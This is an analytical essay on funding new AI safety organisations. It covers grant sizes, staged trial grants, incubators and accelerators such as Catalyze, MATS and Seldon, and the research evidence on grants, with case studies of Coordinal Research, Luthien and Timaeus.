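Mehta suspects that a grant too small for the work can be worse than none, because it keeps founders trying without giving them the means to succeed. His arithmetic is sound. He puts computing and contractors at more than half of the $125,000, which leaves at most $62,500 to pay two people for six months. Each would earn at most $62,500 a year, which is below the bottom of Timaeus's range and very little to live on near San Francisco.

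Any harm was mostly lost time. At the rate Anthropic pays its fellows, a year's work by two people is worth about $400,000, more than three times what the investor put in. When an investment leads two capable engineers to spend a year on something that cannot succeed, the field loses far more than the money invested. But Mehta was working on the project unpaid before the money came, and might have continued without it. He also gained many new skills.

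His own account suggests another explanation for the failure, though. His best result took a month and $30,000 of computing, and it used Claude Sonnet 4, which was released in May 2025, when he had only recently received the money. He thinks he should have ignored the platform and run those experiments six to ten months earlier. The $125,000 would easily have covered them. So the money was too little for the product he wanted to build, but probably enough to find out whether his system could do research.

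An earlier result might not have saved Coordinal either. Newer AI models soon matched or beat his scores, and Anthropic's coding tool came to include several features he had built. With $1 million in 2025, he might have spent another year on a product that the AI companies were about to make unnecessary. Coordinal also went through two co-founder splits and changes of plan, so this one case can't show how much the size of the grant mattered.

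Studies of government grants to companies isolate the effect of the money better. From 2014, the European Union offered small firms either €50,000 to check that an idea was feasible or €0.5 million to €2.5 million to develop it. *The Causal Effects of R&D Grants* (Santoleri, Mina and colleagues, 2022) compared firms that narrowly won the larger grants with firms that narrowly lost. The winners grew faster, failed less often and were at least twice as likely to raise private investment. The €50,000 grants had no effect on firms' performance. The paper attributes this partly to the size of the grants and partly to their use for work that was still far from a marketable product.

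A small first grant can do more than a larger second one. The US Department of Energy gives small firms a first award of about $150,000, and winners can apply for $1 million some months later. In *Financing Innovation*, Howell (2017) found that the first award roughly doubled a firm's chance of getting venture capital, while the second had almost no measurable effect. NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a later summary of Howell's research, explains that almost 40% of first-stage winners never applied for the second award, and that many of them had already found investors. The larger grant therefore went to a weaker group of firms, and its rules stopped them from changing their business strategy.

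Neither study found that small grants hurt the firms that got them. But both measured outcomes such as patents, revenue and survival, which don't capture what other people lose when a founder wastes two years on a hopeless company. The studies support the weaker half of Mehta's claim, that a grant can be too small to make any difference.

Early money seems to have worked for Timaeus, an AI safety organisation. Its founder, Jesse Hoogland, says in *When you donate can matter more than where* that support from Manifund was the team's first research funding and let it start months earlier. About six months after taking up its main idea, Timaeus reported that it had validated the idea's basic premises, though it was paying well below the usual rates and had money only until October. In a later funding request, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, Timaeus built on those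 results and sought enough money to extend its runway from six months to about a year.

That is Timaeus's own assessment of its research, so it deserves some caution. But the team had chosen a question it could start on cheaply. It was still working with small networks, and it aimed to analyse GPT-2, a 2019 language model that runs on a laptop, by the end of that year. Coordinal's founders, by contrast, thought they had to build a platform before they had anything to show.

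### Paying for a trial first

The usual case for small first grants is that they help funders learn whether a project is worth more money. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) illustrates this with a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000. It returns $100 on average, so nobody should fund it outright. But if one such project in ten passes an early test, and those that pass have a 10% chance of success, a project that passes is worth $1,000 on average, or $890 after the $110. The investor spends the $110 only if the project passes, which happens one time in ten, so the test is worth paying for at any price below $89.

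The result depends on how much a funder learns from the test. If nine in ten projects passed, a pass would raise the chance of success from 1% to only about 1.1%, and the test would be worth $1. A funder learns similarly little from a first grant that ends in a polished demonstration most teams could have produced.

Even good investors struggle to pick winners, so they have reason to want tests. At one successful venture capital firm that Kerr and colleagues studied, the correlation between the partners' initial scores and the eventual returns was 0.1. The data cover only companies the firm backed, so the partners may have been better at spotting the ones to avoid. About 55% of American start-ups that first raised venture capital between 1985 and 2009 lost money for their investors, while the 6% that returned more than five times the investment produced about half of all the returns. *AI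 safety undervalues founders* similarly argues that if good ideas are what the field lacks, it should take a "hits-based approach" and launch more projects.

A donor with $3 million could make three grants of $1 million at the outset, or give ten teams trial grants of $100,000 each and then give two of them $1 million each. Suppose that one team in five is strong, meaning that it would achieve something important with $1 million, and that the donor can't tell which teams are strong. After the trials, the donor picks two teams at random from those that passed. If fewer than two passed, the donor fills the remaining places with teams that didn't.

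| Plan | Strong teams that pass | Weak teams that pass | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three large grants at the outset | no trial | no trial | 0.60 |
| Trials that tell teams apart well | 80% | 10% | 1.13 |
| Trials that tell them apart poorly | 50% | 25% | 0.63 |
| Trials that reveal nothing | same as weak | same as strong | 0.40 |

Good trials nearly double the number of successes, but useless ones reduce it by a third because they use up the money for one of the large grants. A trial must raise a chosen team's chance of success from 20% to 30% to break even.

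A trial grant that is too small tends not to help the donor tell strong teams from weak ones. If every team runs out of money halfway through, they all come back with an unfinished system and a request for more. The donor then has to choose based on the founders' reputations, which were known before the trial.

The comparison should also count founders' time. Six months of two people's work is worth about $200,000 at the Anthropic fellowship rate, so even if the whole $100,000 goes on pay, each pair gives up another $100,000. Across ten pairs that adds $1 million, which makes four large grants the fair comparison, and those would produce 0.8 successes. Good trials still produce more than that, but poor ones now produce clearly fewer.

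Trials also make less sense for a donor who can already pick well. Giving large grants at the outset to three teams with a 70% chance each would produce 2.1 successes on average, while the staged plan's two large grants could produce at most two. Coefficient Giving wants to "bet big from the start" when it has high conviction, which is how it justifies its grant to Resolution, led by the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving. That may be right for a leader with a long record, but it would be a strange way to fund two people just out of an incubator.

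Even a good result only helps if a funder acts on it. Kerr and colleagues describe "financing risk", the danger that a sound project can't raise money for its next stage. Arkose, a nonprofit that tried to interest experienced machine learning researchers in safety, may be an example. It had held calls with 311 of them by June 2025. About half gave feedback straight afterwards, and 78% of those said the call had sped up their involvement. Arkose applied to all the major funders of this kind of work, heard little or nothing about why they refused, and closed for lack of money. The funders may have had good reasons, because what people say right after a friendly call is weak evidence that they will change careers, but Arkose never learned what evidence would have changed the funders' minds.

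### The smallest useful grant

A first grant has to pay for the work that produces a telling result, and then keep the team together until somebody decides what to do about it:

smallest useful grant = one-off costs + monthly spending × (months to a result + months to a decision)

If the result takes four months, the length of an Anthropic fellowship, and the decision takes three, the lean team needs $145,000 and the team with the larger budget needs $425,000. If the decision takes seven months, they need $225,000 and $665,000. By this measure, Coordinal's $125,000 was a little short even for a lean team, although its founders made it last longer by paying themselves very little.

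As a rough comparison, the fellowship spends about $127,000 on one person's stipend and computing over four months, and also provides a mentor, a choice of ready-made projects and a workspace. Anthropic says over 65% of fellows have published work from the programme. A new organisation that wants to run a similar experiment for $50,000 therefore needs a question that is much cheaper to study, or founders with savings. Policy research and mathematics need less computing, so $50,000 goes further there.

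Funders can lower the minimum a team needs by agreeing at the start what result would earn the next grant, and by promising to decide quickly once the team has that result. They can also hold back part of the money until the team reaches a milestone, which gives the team a clear goal and saves it from applying again. If the wait for a decision falls from three months to two weeks, the lean team needs $95,000 instead of $145,000, and the other team needs $275,000 instead of $425,000.

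## What do incubators and accelerators add to the money?

A seed grant gives two founders money, but not the mentor and desk that come with an Anthropic fellowship. Incubators and accelerators provide much of what the grant doesn't, including a co-founder, advice, introductions to funders, a workspace and a deadline, usually with some cash. Few programmes are strong on all of these, and one of the best known gives no cash.

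### What the programmes supply

Catalyze Impact, a nonprofit incubator that ran its pilot in the winter of 2024/25, put most of its effort into matching co-founders. It recruited a mix of technical and operational people and had them work on joint projects online in November and December. Pairs who wanted to continue, and whom Catalyze judged a good fit, spent January in London building their organisation. BlueDot's *Incubator Week* instead asks applicants to bring a friend or colleague, because BlueDot thinks most people have already met the person they should found something with. Founders can learn less about a partnership in five days than in two months of projects, but old colleagues already have years of experience with each other.

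Neither method guarantees a lasting match. Ronak Mehta, who went through Catalyze and later split from two co-founders at Coordinal Research, now thinks the demand for a co-founder is partly a hedge for funders. A funder benefits from having two founders because one can carry on if the other leaves, but a bad match mostly harms the founders.

Programmes advise founders in different ways. Seldon Labs runs a for-profit accelerator in San Francisco for AI security companies and helps founders choose a problem, find customers and set up their governance. Surplus, a San Francisco incubator for software start-ups organised by Manifund and the venue Mox, focuses on design, distribution and sales, which Manifund thinks AI models still do badly. The Founders Residency at Constellation, a Berkeley research centre that houses more than 25 AI safety organisations, has no curriculum. Each team can consult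 a "Residency Partner" on the staff about decisions, and otherwise learns from other people in the building.

For a team that nobody has heard of, introductions to funders may be worth more than advice. Catalyze Impact assembled a circle of donors who could give at least $15,000 a year and a network of investors who could invest at least $20,000. Each round presents the donors with three to six proposals and takes each donor two to ten hours. Teams could hope to raise about $50,000 to $300,000. Constellation introduces its residents to funders who make grants of $250,000 or more, though it expects most of the teams it accepts to have money already.

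Incubators give founders deadlines, which cost almost nothing to provide. In BlueDot's early incubator weeks in London, participants spent Monday working out how a threat might develop, were expected to have called leading experts by Tuesday evening, and pitched for money on Friday. Manifund describes an incubator as "a commitment device". Mehta's experience supports this. He kept his work to himself for months because he never thought it was ready, and he gave his friend the failed demonstration only when he reached a deadline he had more or less set himself.

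| Programme | Length and place | Co-founder | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyze Impact (pilot) | Two months online, then a month in London | Matches participants | Stipend on request, and a pitch to its donors and investors |
| BlueDot Incubator Week | Five days in San Francisco | Applicants bring one | Grant of up to $200,000 |
| Seldon (second batch) | January to April 2026 in San Francisco | Takes existing teams | Investment |
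| Surplus | Three months in San Francisco | Possible match within the group | Seed funding, preferably for companies |
| Constellation Founders Residency | Six months in Berkeley | Optional | None |

Halcyon Futures is closer to a funder than to any of these programmes. Talos Network is piloting an incubator for AI policy organisations in Europe. Surplus and Constellation's Founders Residency are too new to judge by their graduates. Manifund raised $1.5 million for Surplus, which started its first batch in late July 2026. The Founders Residency's next residents arrive in January 2027.

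### Catalyze's pilot and its targets

Catalyze Impact's pilot is the easiest to assess because its founders wrote down their success criteria in advance. In autumn 2023, the organisation sought $635,000 for a three-month programme with 20 participants, or about $32,000 each. Accommodation and stipends made up 46% of the budget, and guest lecturers 2%. An incubator like this mostly buys time for people to work together without needing another salary.

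Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, gave Catalyze Impact $15,000 through Manifund. He wrote that many MATS researchers wanted to start organisations, but most had no business experience and knew few suitable co-founders. He also recommended trying a small version first, in case there were too few people able to lead a research organisation. Catalyze ended up running a smaller programme, with one month in London instead of the planned two. By mid-2024 it had raised about $130,000, half of what it had called the minimum for a reduced programme. Catalyze reports that over 200 people applied and that 11 organisations came out of the programme.

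Catalyze wanted at least 30% of its organisations, or four in a group of 11, to raise more than $1 million each within a year. Judging by what the founders asked for, that was always unlikely. Catalyze Impact's introduction to the group, published as the programme ended, lists only one organisation seeking more than $1 million, TamperSec, and one that named no figure, Netholabs. Even with all the money it asked for, every other team would have needed a second round within the year to pass $1 million.

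The table lists those requests and each organisation's latest known status. "Unconfirmed" means the organisation may be thriving or may have closed.

| Organisation | Plan in early 2025 | Money sought | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyra Research | Automate safety research | $100,000 | Became Coordinal Research; dormant since 2026 |
| Jacques Thibodeau's unnamed company | Automate safety research | $400,000 | Joined Lyra in Coordinal Research; dormant since 2026 |
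| Luthien | Tools to contain AI systems that may misbehave | $500,000 | Became a company in 2026; ended the same year |
| Wiser Human | Test safeguards on AI agents | $400,000 | Finished its first project and planned more |
| AI Leadership Collective | Fellowship for safety-minded staff at AI companies | $264,000 for six months | A co-founder reported seed funding for a communications project in 2025; since then unconfirmed |
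| TamperSec | Tamper-detecting casing for AI hardware | Up to $2 million | Unconfirmed |
| Netholabs | Brain recordings from mice, to emulate whole brains | No figure | Unconfirmed |
| More Light | Protection for insiders at AI companies | About $700,000 | Unconfirmed |
| Live Theory | Research tools that adapt to their context | $100,000 to $500,000 | Unconfirmed |
| Anchor Research | Tests of AI agents that run for days or weeks | $50,000 to $200,000 | Unconfirmed |
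| Aintelope | Safety mechanisms modelled on animal behaviour | 475,000 (currency not given) | Unconfirmed |

Some months after the programme, Catalyze named Luthien, Wiser Human and Coordinal as promising examples. Its donors and investors had given nearly $190,000 to Luthien, $15,000 to Wiser Human and $110,000 to Coordinal. By the end of August 2026, two of the three had stopped.

Luthien's end is less well documented than Coordinal's. Luthien changed from a nonprofit to a public benefit corporation in early 2026, partly because it had joined Seldon's second batch, which took only for-profits, and partly because grants came too slowly. Its founder, Jai Dhyani, now describes Luthien in the past tense. *Creating conditions for cooperative strategies to dominate adversarial ones among near-future AIs* describes his next project, Separatrix, which aims to find ways to test AI models without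 deceiving them. He started it partly with about $30,000 left over from Luthien. On Manifund, he has received about $205,000 for Separatrix, compared with about $170,000 for Luthien. If Catalyze helped Dhyani become a founder whom donors trust, some of the benefit of incubating Luthien has outlasted the organisation, which a table of organisations won't show.

Longterm Wiki's *The Program*, a copy of Catalyze's website from March 2026, reports that about 15 organisations had been incubated and that most had raised "6 or 7 figures", which means between $100,000 and just under $10 million. Because that range is so wide and the total includes organisations from after the pilot, these figures don't show whether four of the original 11 had passed $1 million, or whether any had.

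The research target was at least four papers at top machine learning conferences within two years, so the organisations have until early 2027 to meet it. Wiser Human has published a preprint, based on 60,000 tests, on how AI agents should report a conflict between their task and the rules. It spent the project's whole budget on computing. The preprint is finished research, though not a conference paper, from a team that had asked for $400,000 and received $15,000 through Catalyze.

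Catalyze, which built its programme around matching co-founders, also hoped that 60% of participants would find one there and still be working with them four months after it ended. Seven of the 11 organisations listed only one founder at the end. Two of those founders, Mehta and Thibodeau, had met on the programme and were about to join forces, and they worked together until October. Counting them, 11 of the 16 listed founders, or 69%, had a partner. Some of those partners may have known each other beforehand, and the list leaves out participants who left without an organisation, so the true figure could be well below the target.

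Participants estimated that Catalyze had sped up their founding by about 11 months on average. At the end of the online phase, 66% said the time had been at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done, and 85% said so at the end of the London phase. Selection could explain some of that rise, because people who had failed to find a partner, or whom Catalyze had turned down, were less likely to be in London to answer.

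Mehta said at the time that he couldn't imagine Coordinal existing without Catalyze. If he was right, Catalyze had a large counterfactual impact, but it also helped start a project that took more than a year of his life and that he now thinks might have gone better with no organisation at all. In its own proposal, Catalyze had already rated the chance that many of its organisations would fail to have a big impact as medium to high, and had named poor co-founder fit, unhelpful research plans and lack of money among the likely causes.

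Catalyze has since changed its method. In autumn 2025 it planned to run several programmes a year, but by March 2026 its website listed mainly one-to-one support for founders, with a stipend.

### MATS as a source of founders

MATS aims to train researchers rather than start organisations, but it provides much of what an incubator does. Its summer 2026 programme offered 12 weeks with a mentor, a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 of computing, housing and a research manager. About three-quarters of fellows continue for another 6 to 12 months. MATS reports that around 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups, including Apollo Research, Timaeus and Theorem. If that share applies to all 446 fellows from its first four years, about 45 of them have co-founded a start-up. The number of start-ups would be smaller, because co-founders often come from the same programme. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's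 chief executive, says Apollo almost certainly would not have happened without MATS.

In a 2025 alumni survey with 123 respondents, MATS asked what about the programme had made a difference. Better research or technical skills came up 32 times, a stronger CV 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. Skills were the most common single answer, but the other three together came up more than twice as often. A reference helps people get hired or funded without making them better at the work. The field gains a lot when a reference lets a funder recognise a good team it would otherwise have ignored, but nothing when it only decides which of two equally good teams gets a grant.

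MATS treats the survey as an upper bound because successful alumni are more likely to reply. It also made offers to only about 120 of the roughly 2,200 people who applied to its summer 2026 programme. People who can get through that selection were more likely than most to start something even without the programme.

### Why money raised proves little

Suppose that 100 teams apply to an accelerator, and 20 of them would raise money without any help. The accelerator's judges are good, so six of the ten teams they pick come from those 20. The programme then helps one more team raise money that it wouldn't have raised otherwise. Seven of the accelerator's ten teams (70%) raise money, compared with 14 of the 90 it turned down (16%). The gap is 54 percentage points, but the programme caused only 10 of them.

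Seldon Labs reports that its first batch raised more than $10 million and signed contracts with Anthropic and xAI. When Charbel-Raphael Segerie asked on Manifund about its counterfactual impact, Seldon's co-founder Esben Kran said Seldon was responsible for at least $565,000 of direct investment that the companies would not otherwise have received. That amount is less than 6% of the total raised. He also credited Seldon with the success of Workshop Labs' funding round, as Workshop Labs itself had, and with blocking an investor who he thought might have wrecked another company's mission two years later. He may be right about the investor, but nobody can check this.

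Seldon names three companies from that batch, Andon Labs, Lucid Computing and Workshop Labs, and refers to the rest as "others". A survival rate can't be calculated from three chosen successes. BlueDot similarly reports 50 past participants and over $10 million of outside funding, without saying how many organisations share the money. For its first incubator week, both the number of participants and the number of start-ups backed are known. There were seven participants, and BlueDot put £50,000 into one start-up, Exona, which works on pricing the risk of AI models.

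Several programmes can also claim the same company. MATS and Seldon both list Workshop Labs among their start-ups. Dhyani went through MATS, Catalyze and Seldon with one project or another. When TamperSec left Catalyze, it named three other backers: Impact Academy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and a programme run by Entrepreneur First. Coordinal's first investor heard the founders pitch at Catalyze, then met Mehta again through a coworking space before investing, so Catalyze and the coworking space can both fairly claim some credit for the investment.

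### Three studies that deal with selection

Researchers have studied ordinary accelerators with better comparisons. *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2018) examined Start-Up Chile, a government programme that gave young companies cash and shared office space without taking equity. Judges scored the applicants, so the paper could compare companies just above the admission cut-off with companies just below it, which were nearly identical except that one group got in. It found no evidence that cash and office space alone improved performance.

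A smaller group of Start-Up Chile's participants, chosen by a second competition, also received business training and advice. In the same kind of comparison at that cut-off, the full package significantly improved companies' performance, including how much money they raised. The training group already had the cash and desk space, so the result doesn't show that training would work without them. Winning a second competition may also have helped companies raise money by impressing investors. The comparison covers only companies near the cut-off, which may gain more or less than the best ones.

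In *Do Accelerators Work? If So, How?*, Hallen, Cohen and Bingham (2020) examined whether accelerators teach companies anything or merely pick good ones and give them a credential. They compared companies that went through American accelerators with companies that nearly got in, and also interviewed people involved. They concluded that accelerators can improve companies' development, at least partly because companies learn from intensive consultation with a wide range of mentors, customers and peers. Companies that nearly got in are a much better comparison than the average start-up, although an accelerator's staff may have had a good reason for preferring the companies they took.

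Yu's *How Do Accelerators Impact the Performance of High-Technology Ventures?* (2020) compares about 900 accelerator companies with similar companies that hadn't been through an accelerator. The accelerator companies closed earlier and more often, and those that closed had raised less money by then. Yu argues that accelerators help founders find out sooner how good their company is, so weak companies close before they use up more money. Matching can't remove every difference between the groups, though, and accelerators may simply have attracted riskier companies. If Yu is right, one of an accelerator's main jobs is to help founders of weak companies see that they should stop, and a programme whose graduates all survive may be failing at it.

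### What should carry over to nonprofit research groups

The finding about advice probably applies best to AI safety organisations. Safety researchers who start an organisation are often in their first management job, and they can spend a year on the wrong thing as easily as software founders can. Regular meetings with outsiders who expected to see results might have got Mehta to show his work and run his best experiments sooner. But the advisers have to know the field. A mentor who has sold software can tell a founder whether customers will pay for a monitoring tool, but not whether it would catch an AI system that was trying to evade it.

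The Chilean result on cash and desks is a weaker guide. It doesn't show that money is useless, and a nonprofit with nothing to sell may depend on its first grant more than a company does. Howell's study of first government awards also suggests that early money can help. Constellation's argument for shared space depends on who else works there. A team in its building can ask the people who developed a method why an experiment failed, and may meet its first engineer at lunch. Start-ups from many industries shared the space in Santiago, so it couldn't offer those benefits, and the study doesn't test Constellation's argument.

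Closing a hopeless project sooner would be at least as valuable in AI safety as elsewhere, since its founders could usually be doing other safety work. But companies learn that they are weak from customers who don't buy and investors who don't return calls, while a nonprofit hears mainly from funders, who often don't explain a refusal. Three months may also be too short for a research idea to fail clearly. The founders in Catalyze's programme left with plans to raise money for six months or a year, and the programme didn't require them to say what result would make them stop. A programme could ask for that in writing before the final pitch.

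Of the measures used for company accelerators, speed carries over worst to safety organisations. Getting to market 11 months sooner probably helps a company, but moving faster helps a safety organisation only if it is working on something useful. A commenter on Catalyze's early plan, *AI Safety Research Organization Incubation Program*, argued that incubators tend to select organisations that move efficiently over ones that have chosen well what to work on. The commenter thought the choice mattered more, because the impact of different directions can vary a hundredfold and can be negative. Organisations can change direction later, but the commenter thought they rarely do so radically unless they were open to it from the start. Catalyze planned to have a panel of experts with differing views judge the research proposals, which would help if the experts really disagreed.

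AI safety programmes could run the Chilean comparison on themselves. MATS already has much of the data. For its summer 2026 programme, it scored applicants against set criteria, sent about 600 to the final stage, and had each group of mentors rank its candidates. Candidates who narrowly missed an offer are a natural comparison for those who narrowly received one. MATS would have to follow both for several years and count how many of each started an organisation that did useful work.

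## Does a first grant make the next one easier to get?

A first grant could help a team raise more money in three ways. It pays for work that the team can show to other funders. It signals quality, because somebody has looked at the team and decided to back it. It also brings contacts, since the grantmaker now has a reason to introduce the team to others. How large a first grant needs to be depends on which of these matters most. If the next funder is persuaded by the work, the grant has to be large enough to produce some, but if approval is enough, $5,000 from someone other funders trust might help almost as much as $200,000.

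A grant can also make the next one harder to get. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process, for example, a team that has just received money has a weaker case for more.

### What an approval is worth

Take 1,000 new teams, of which 100 are strong. A funder backs 60% of the strong teams and 15% of the weak ones, which comes to 60 strong teams and 135 weak ones. The chance that a funded team is strong is therefore 60 in 195, or about 31%. The funder also refuses 40 strong teams and 765 weak ones, so a refused team has about a 5% chance of being strong. This is an application of Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

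chance that a funded team is strong = (0.6 × 0.1) ÷ (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.15 × 0.9) = 0.31

The table adds a second funder that is as accurate as the first. In some rows, the second funder does its own review, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first funder's. In one row, it backs whatever the first funder backed.

| What a later funder knows about a team | Strong teams | Weak teams | Chance the team is strong |
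|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| One funder backed it | 60 | 135 | 31% |
| One funder refused it | 40 | 765 | 5% |
| Two funders backed it after separate reviews | 36 | 20 | 64% |
| Two funders backed it, the second by copying | 60 | 135 | 31% |
| One funder refused it, another backed it after its own review | 24 | 115 | 17% |

A second funder that copies the first adds no information, because it backs the 135 weak teams as readily as the 60 strong ones. A third funder that sees two grants and assumes both funders reviewed the team carefully would put the chance that the team is strong at 64%, when it is 31%. If the second funder copies half the time and does its own review the other half, the chance is about 38%.

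Copying still makes sense for a funder with no time to review teams, since a 31% success rate is much better than 10%. But then nobody reconsiders the 40 strong teams that the first funder refused. A second funder who reviewed all the refused teams would back 24 of those 40, along with 115 weak teams. Most funders would dislike that success rate, but a grant would probably make the most difference to those 24 teams.

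### Comparing applicants at the cut-off

Even if the grant did nothing, funded teams would later raise more than rejected ones because more of them are strong. The best studies, such as the one of Start-Up Chile, avoid this selection effect by comparing applicants just above a cut-off with those just below it.

If officials rank ten applicants and the budget covers two, the applicants ranked second and third are probably about equally good, and only the size of the budget decides which of them gets the money. Over hundreds of such competitions, a sudden jump in later success at the cut-off is good evidence that the grant caused it. But the method requires the losers' names and ranks, which funders rarely release.

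### Energy companies and their investors

*Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), an early version of the study of US Department of Energy grants, used that confidential data. Officials ranked the firms in each competition without knowing how many awards there would be, and a separate office set the number. A typical competition had about ten applicants and one or two winners.

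The first award roughly doubled a firm's chance of getting venture capital, from 10% to 19%. More than half of the effect came within a year. Solar companies gained the most, with their chance rising from about 11% to 35%. The effect was also larger for young firms and when venture capital was scarce, as one would expect if the award helped firms that had few other sources of funding.

The second award had no such effect. Among first-award winners, 19% of those that never applied for the second raised venture capital within two years of the first, compared with 9% of those that applied and lost and 8% of those that applied and won. The second award did support research, though. *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell 2019) found that it doubled a firm's patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. The much smaller first award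 increased them by about 250%, but each award a firm had previously won cut that effect by a fifth.

Howell also tested why the first award attracted investors. If it signalled quality, the officials' rankings should have predicted which firms would do well, but they didn't. Among the winners, highly ranked firms raised venture capital no more often than those that only just got in, and rank made no difference among the losers either. This is as if the funder in the example had backed 15% of the strong teams and 15% of the weak ones, so that a sensible investor could learn nothing from its approval. Nearly all of the 30 or so investors Howell interviewed said that an award carried little information.

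Extra cash doesn't seem to be the explanation either, because then the $1 million award should have done more than the $150,000 one. The remaining explanation is the work the money paid for. Oscilla Power, a Seattle company that generates electricity from ocean waves, won its first award in May 2011 to test its generator and mooring lines. That November it raised $1.6 million from investors, which its chief executive credited to the tests.

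The evidence against signalling is indirect, and Howell does not rule signalling out. The evidence also may not apply well to AI safety. An investor can watch a generator run, but a donor who reads a new team's paper on the inner workings of neural networks often can't tell whether the work matters, and so has more reason to rely on what other funders think.

The terms of an award can also matter. The US Air Force ran some competitions for tightly specified products and others in which firms could propose anything they thought it needed. According to NBER, winning an open competition made firms more likely to raise venture capital. Winning a specified one had no measurable effect on raising venture capital, but it did make firms more likely to win further small-business contracts from the military. A team funded to carry out one funder's list of projects may likewise find it easier to renew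 that funding than to attract other funders.

If a donor can afford only ten follow-on grants, a first grant may just change which ten teams get them. Howell tested for this by checking whether awards had a bigger effect when winners and losers came from the same city, where they would be seeking money from the same investors. The effect was 12 percentage points when rivals were local and 10 when they were distant, a difference small enough to be chance. The test could not show whether winners took investment from firms that never applied. AI safety start-ups depend on far fewer funders than energy companies do, so their winners are more likely to take money from other teams.

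### Scientists who just missed

Research grants are a closer comparison for a nonprofit that will never seek venture capital. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studied a Dutch grant of €250,000 for people who had recently finished a PhD. The title refers to the line in the Gospel of Matthew that those who have will be given more. Every winner scored above every loser, so comparing applicants just above and just below the cut-off is an unusually clean test of the grant's effect.

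Of the applicants who narrowly won, 26% later won a larger mid-career grant, compared with 10% of those who narrowly lost. Over eight years, the narrow winners also raised about €180,000 more from the main Dutch and European competitions, not counting the original grant. They did not publish more papers or attract more citations than the narrow losers, so by those measures the grant had not led to better work that later panels could reward. The grant may have worked as a signal, or it may have given winners time to write a better proposal.

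Part of the difference arose because 59% of the narrow winners applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 40% of the narrow losers. Among those who applied, 44% of the winners and 25% of the losers succeeded. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their 25% success rate, about 15% of them would have won the later grant instead of 10%. Bol and colleagues found that the losers who stopped applying had not left academia or the country. One easy remedy is to tell unsuccessful applicants how close they came. AI safety funders could do this, though they often give no reasons for a refusal.

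The Dutch effect may be unusually large. Across 14 grant programmes run by six science funders in Europe and North America, 26% of early-career winners later won a bigger grant from the same funder, compared with 15% of unsuccessful applicants. Among applicants who scored near the cut-off, the figures were 20% and 18%. Most of the 11-point gap therefore came from funders selecting stronger applicants, and the remaining effect is small and statistically uncertain. As in the Dutch study, winners applied more often for later grants, but reviewers did not clearly score their proposals higher, which suggests that the first grant was not a strong signal of quality to them.

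The evidence that an early refusal helps researchers, as some people argue, may only reflect who stays. Among young biomedical scientists who applied to America's National Institutes of Health between 1990 and 2005, those who narrowly missed a large grant and stayed in the agency's grant system later wrote more highly cited papers than the narrow winners. Over the first five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the most cited 5% in their field, compared with 13.3% for the winners. But a near miss also raised the chance of leaving the system for good by about 13 percentage points, so the people who stayed may simply have been the ones whose work was going well. Results from the 14 programmes support this reading, because the losers' papers did no better than the winners' when the comparison included everybody who narrowly lost, even those who never applied again. Founders who come back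 stronger after a refusal are also easier to find than those who gave up.

### Philanthropic grants to social ventures

Most of this evidence concerns government money. In *How Social Ventures Grow*, Lall and Park studied philanthropic grants instead, using data on 3,401 young companies with a social or environmental aim that had applied to accelerators around the world. Companies that had received a grant went on to borrow more and employ more people, but their revenue was no higher and they raised no more equity investment. Those with a grant of at least $20,000 more than a year earlier raised about 70% more in loans.

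Lenders and investors may view the same grant differently. A lender mainly wants to know that a company can make its repayments, and a grant helps with that. An investor hoping for a large return may take the grant as a sign that the company can't support itself. This could matter to an AI safety company that starts on donations and later seeks venture capital.

This comparison is much weaker than one between applicants just above and just below a cut-off. Lall and Park adjusted for the founders' experience, earlier revenue and other differences, but donors may have picked promising companies based on qualities that surveys don't record. The sample also left out nonprofits, and the follow-up lasted about a year, which is a short time to raise investment.

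### How Timaeus raised its money

Timaeus has one of the better-documented funding histories in AI safety. In its original 2023 proposal on Manifund, the team wrote that it had no other funding but had already sent similar requests to the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed, another grant programme. Manifund's regrantors gave it $143,000 that August. The Survival and Flourishing Fund added $455,000 in the autumn.

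Jesse Hoogland, Timaeus's founder, thinks the first grant helped win the second. He says in Manifund's *Reviewing AI safety regranting* that the grant was public, so other funders could see who was backing the work and why, and he is "pretty sure it played a significant role". Manifund, which made the first grant, thinks Timaeus would probably have got the other money anyway.

The timing doesn't show whether the first grant helped Timaeus get the second. The grants were at most four months apart, which left little time to produce research, so if the first one helped, it was probably as a signal or through contacts. But the team had applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund before Manifund gave it any money, and the fund may just have liked the proposal. In its first four months Timaeus also gave talks at DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI and held a conference in Oxford, which would have made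 it better known.

Timaeus received the larger grants after it had more research to show. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling $1,557,000, which Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025) dates to January 2025. *When you donate can matter more than where*, an essay by Manifund, puts Open Philanthropy's 2025 grants to Timaeus at $2 million and $1.5 million. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving.

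Even Timaeus, one of the field's great fundraising successes, could not count on Manifund, the platform that had first backed it. According to its *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026), the team asked for $670,000 in a later appeal there and received $80,680, about an eighth. It never attempted one of the four projects it had proposed, and it did not build its planned detector for hidden "backdoors" in AI models. Someone else independently carried out a similar project successfully. Britain's AI Security Institute, Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund kept Timaeus going.

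In the same essay, Manifund treats the 2023 grants as if they were shares. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's $160 million, or $32 million, and divides that by the roughly $600,000 Timaeus raised in 2023, for a 53-fold return. By that calculation, Manifund's $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million its regranting programme had given out in total. The 20% is a guess, and at 5% the return would be 13-fold. More fundamentally, Manifund is counting money raised as though it were good done. A large grant from Coefficient Giving shows the funder's high hopes for Resolution, which had only just started.

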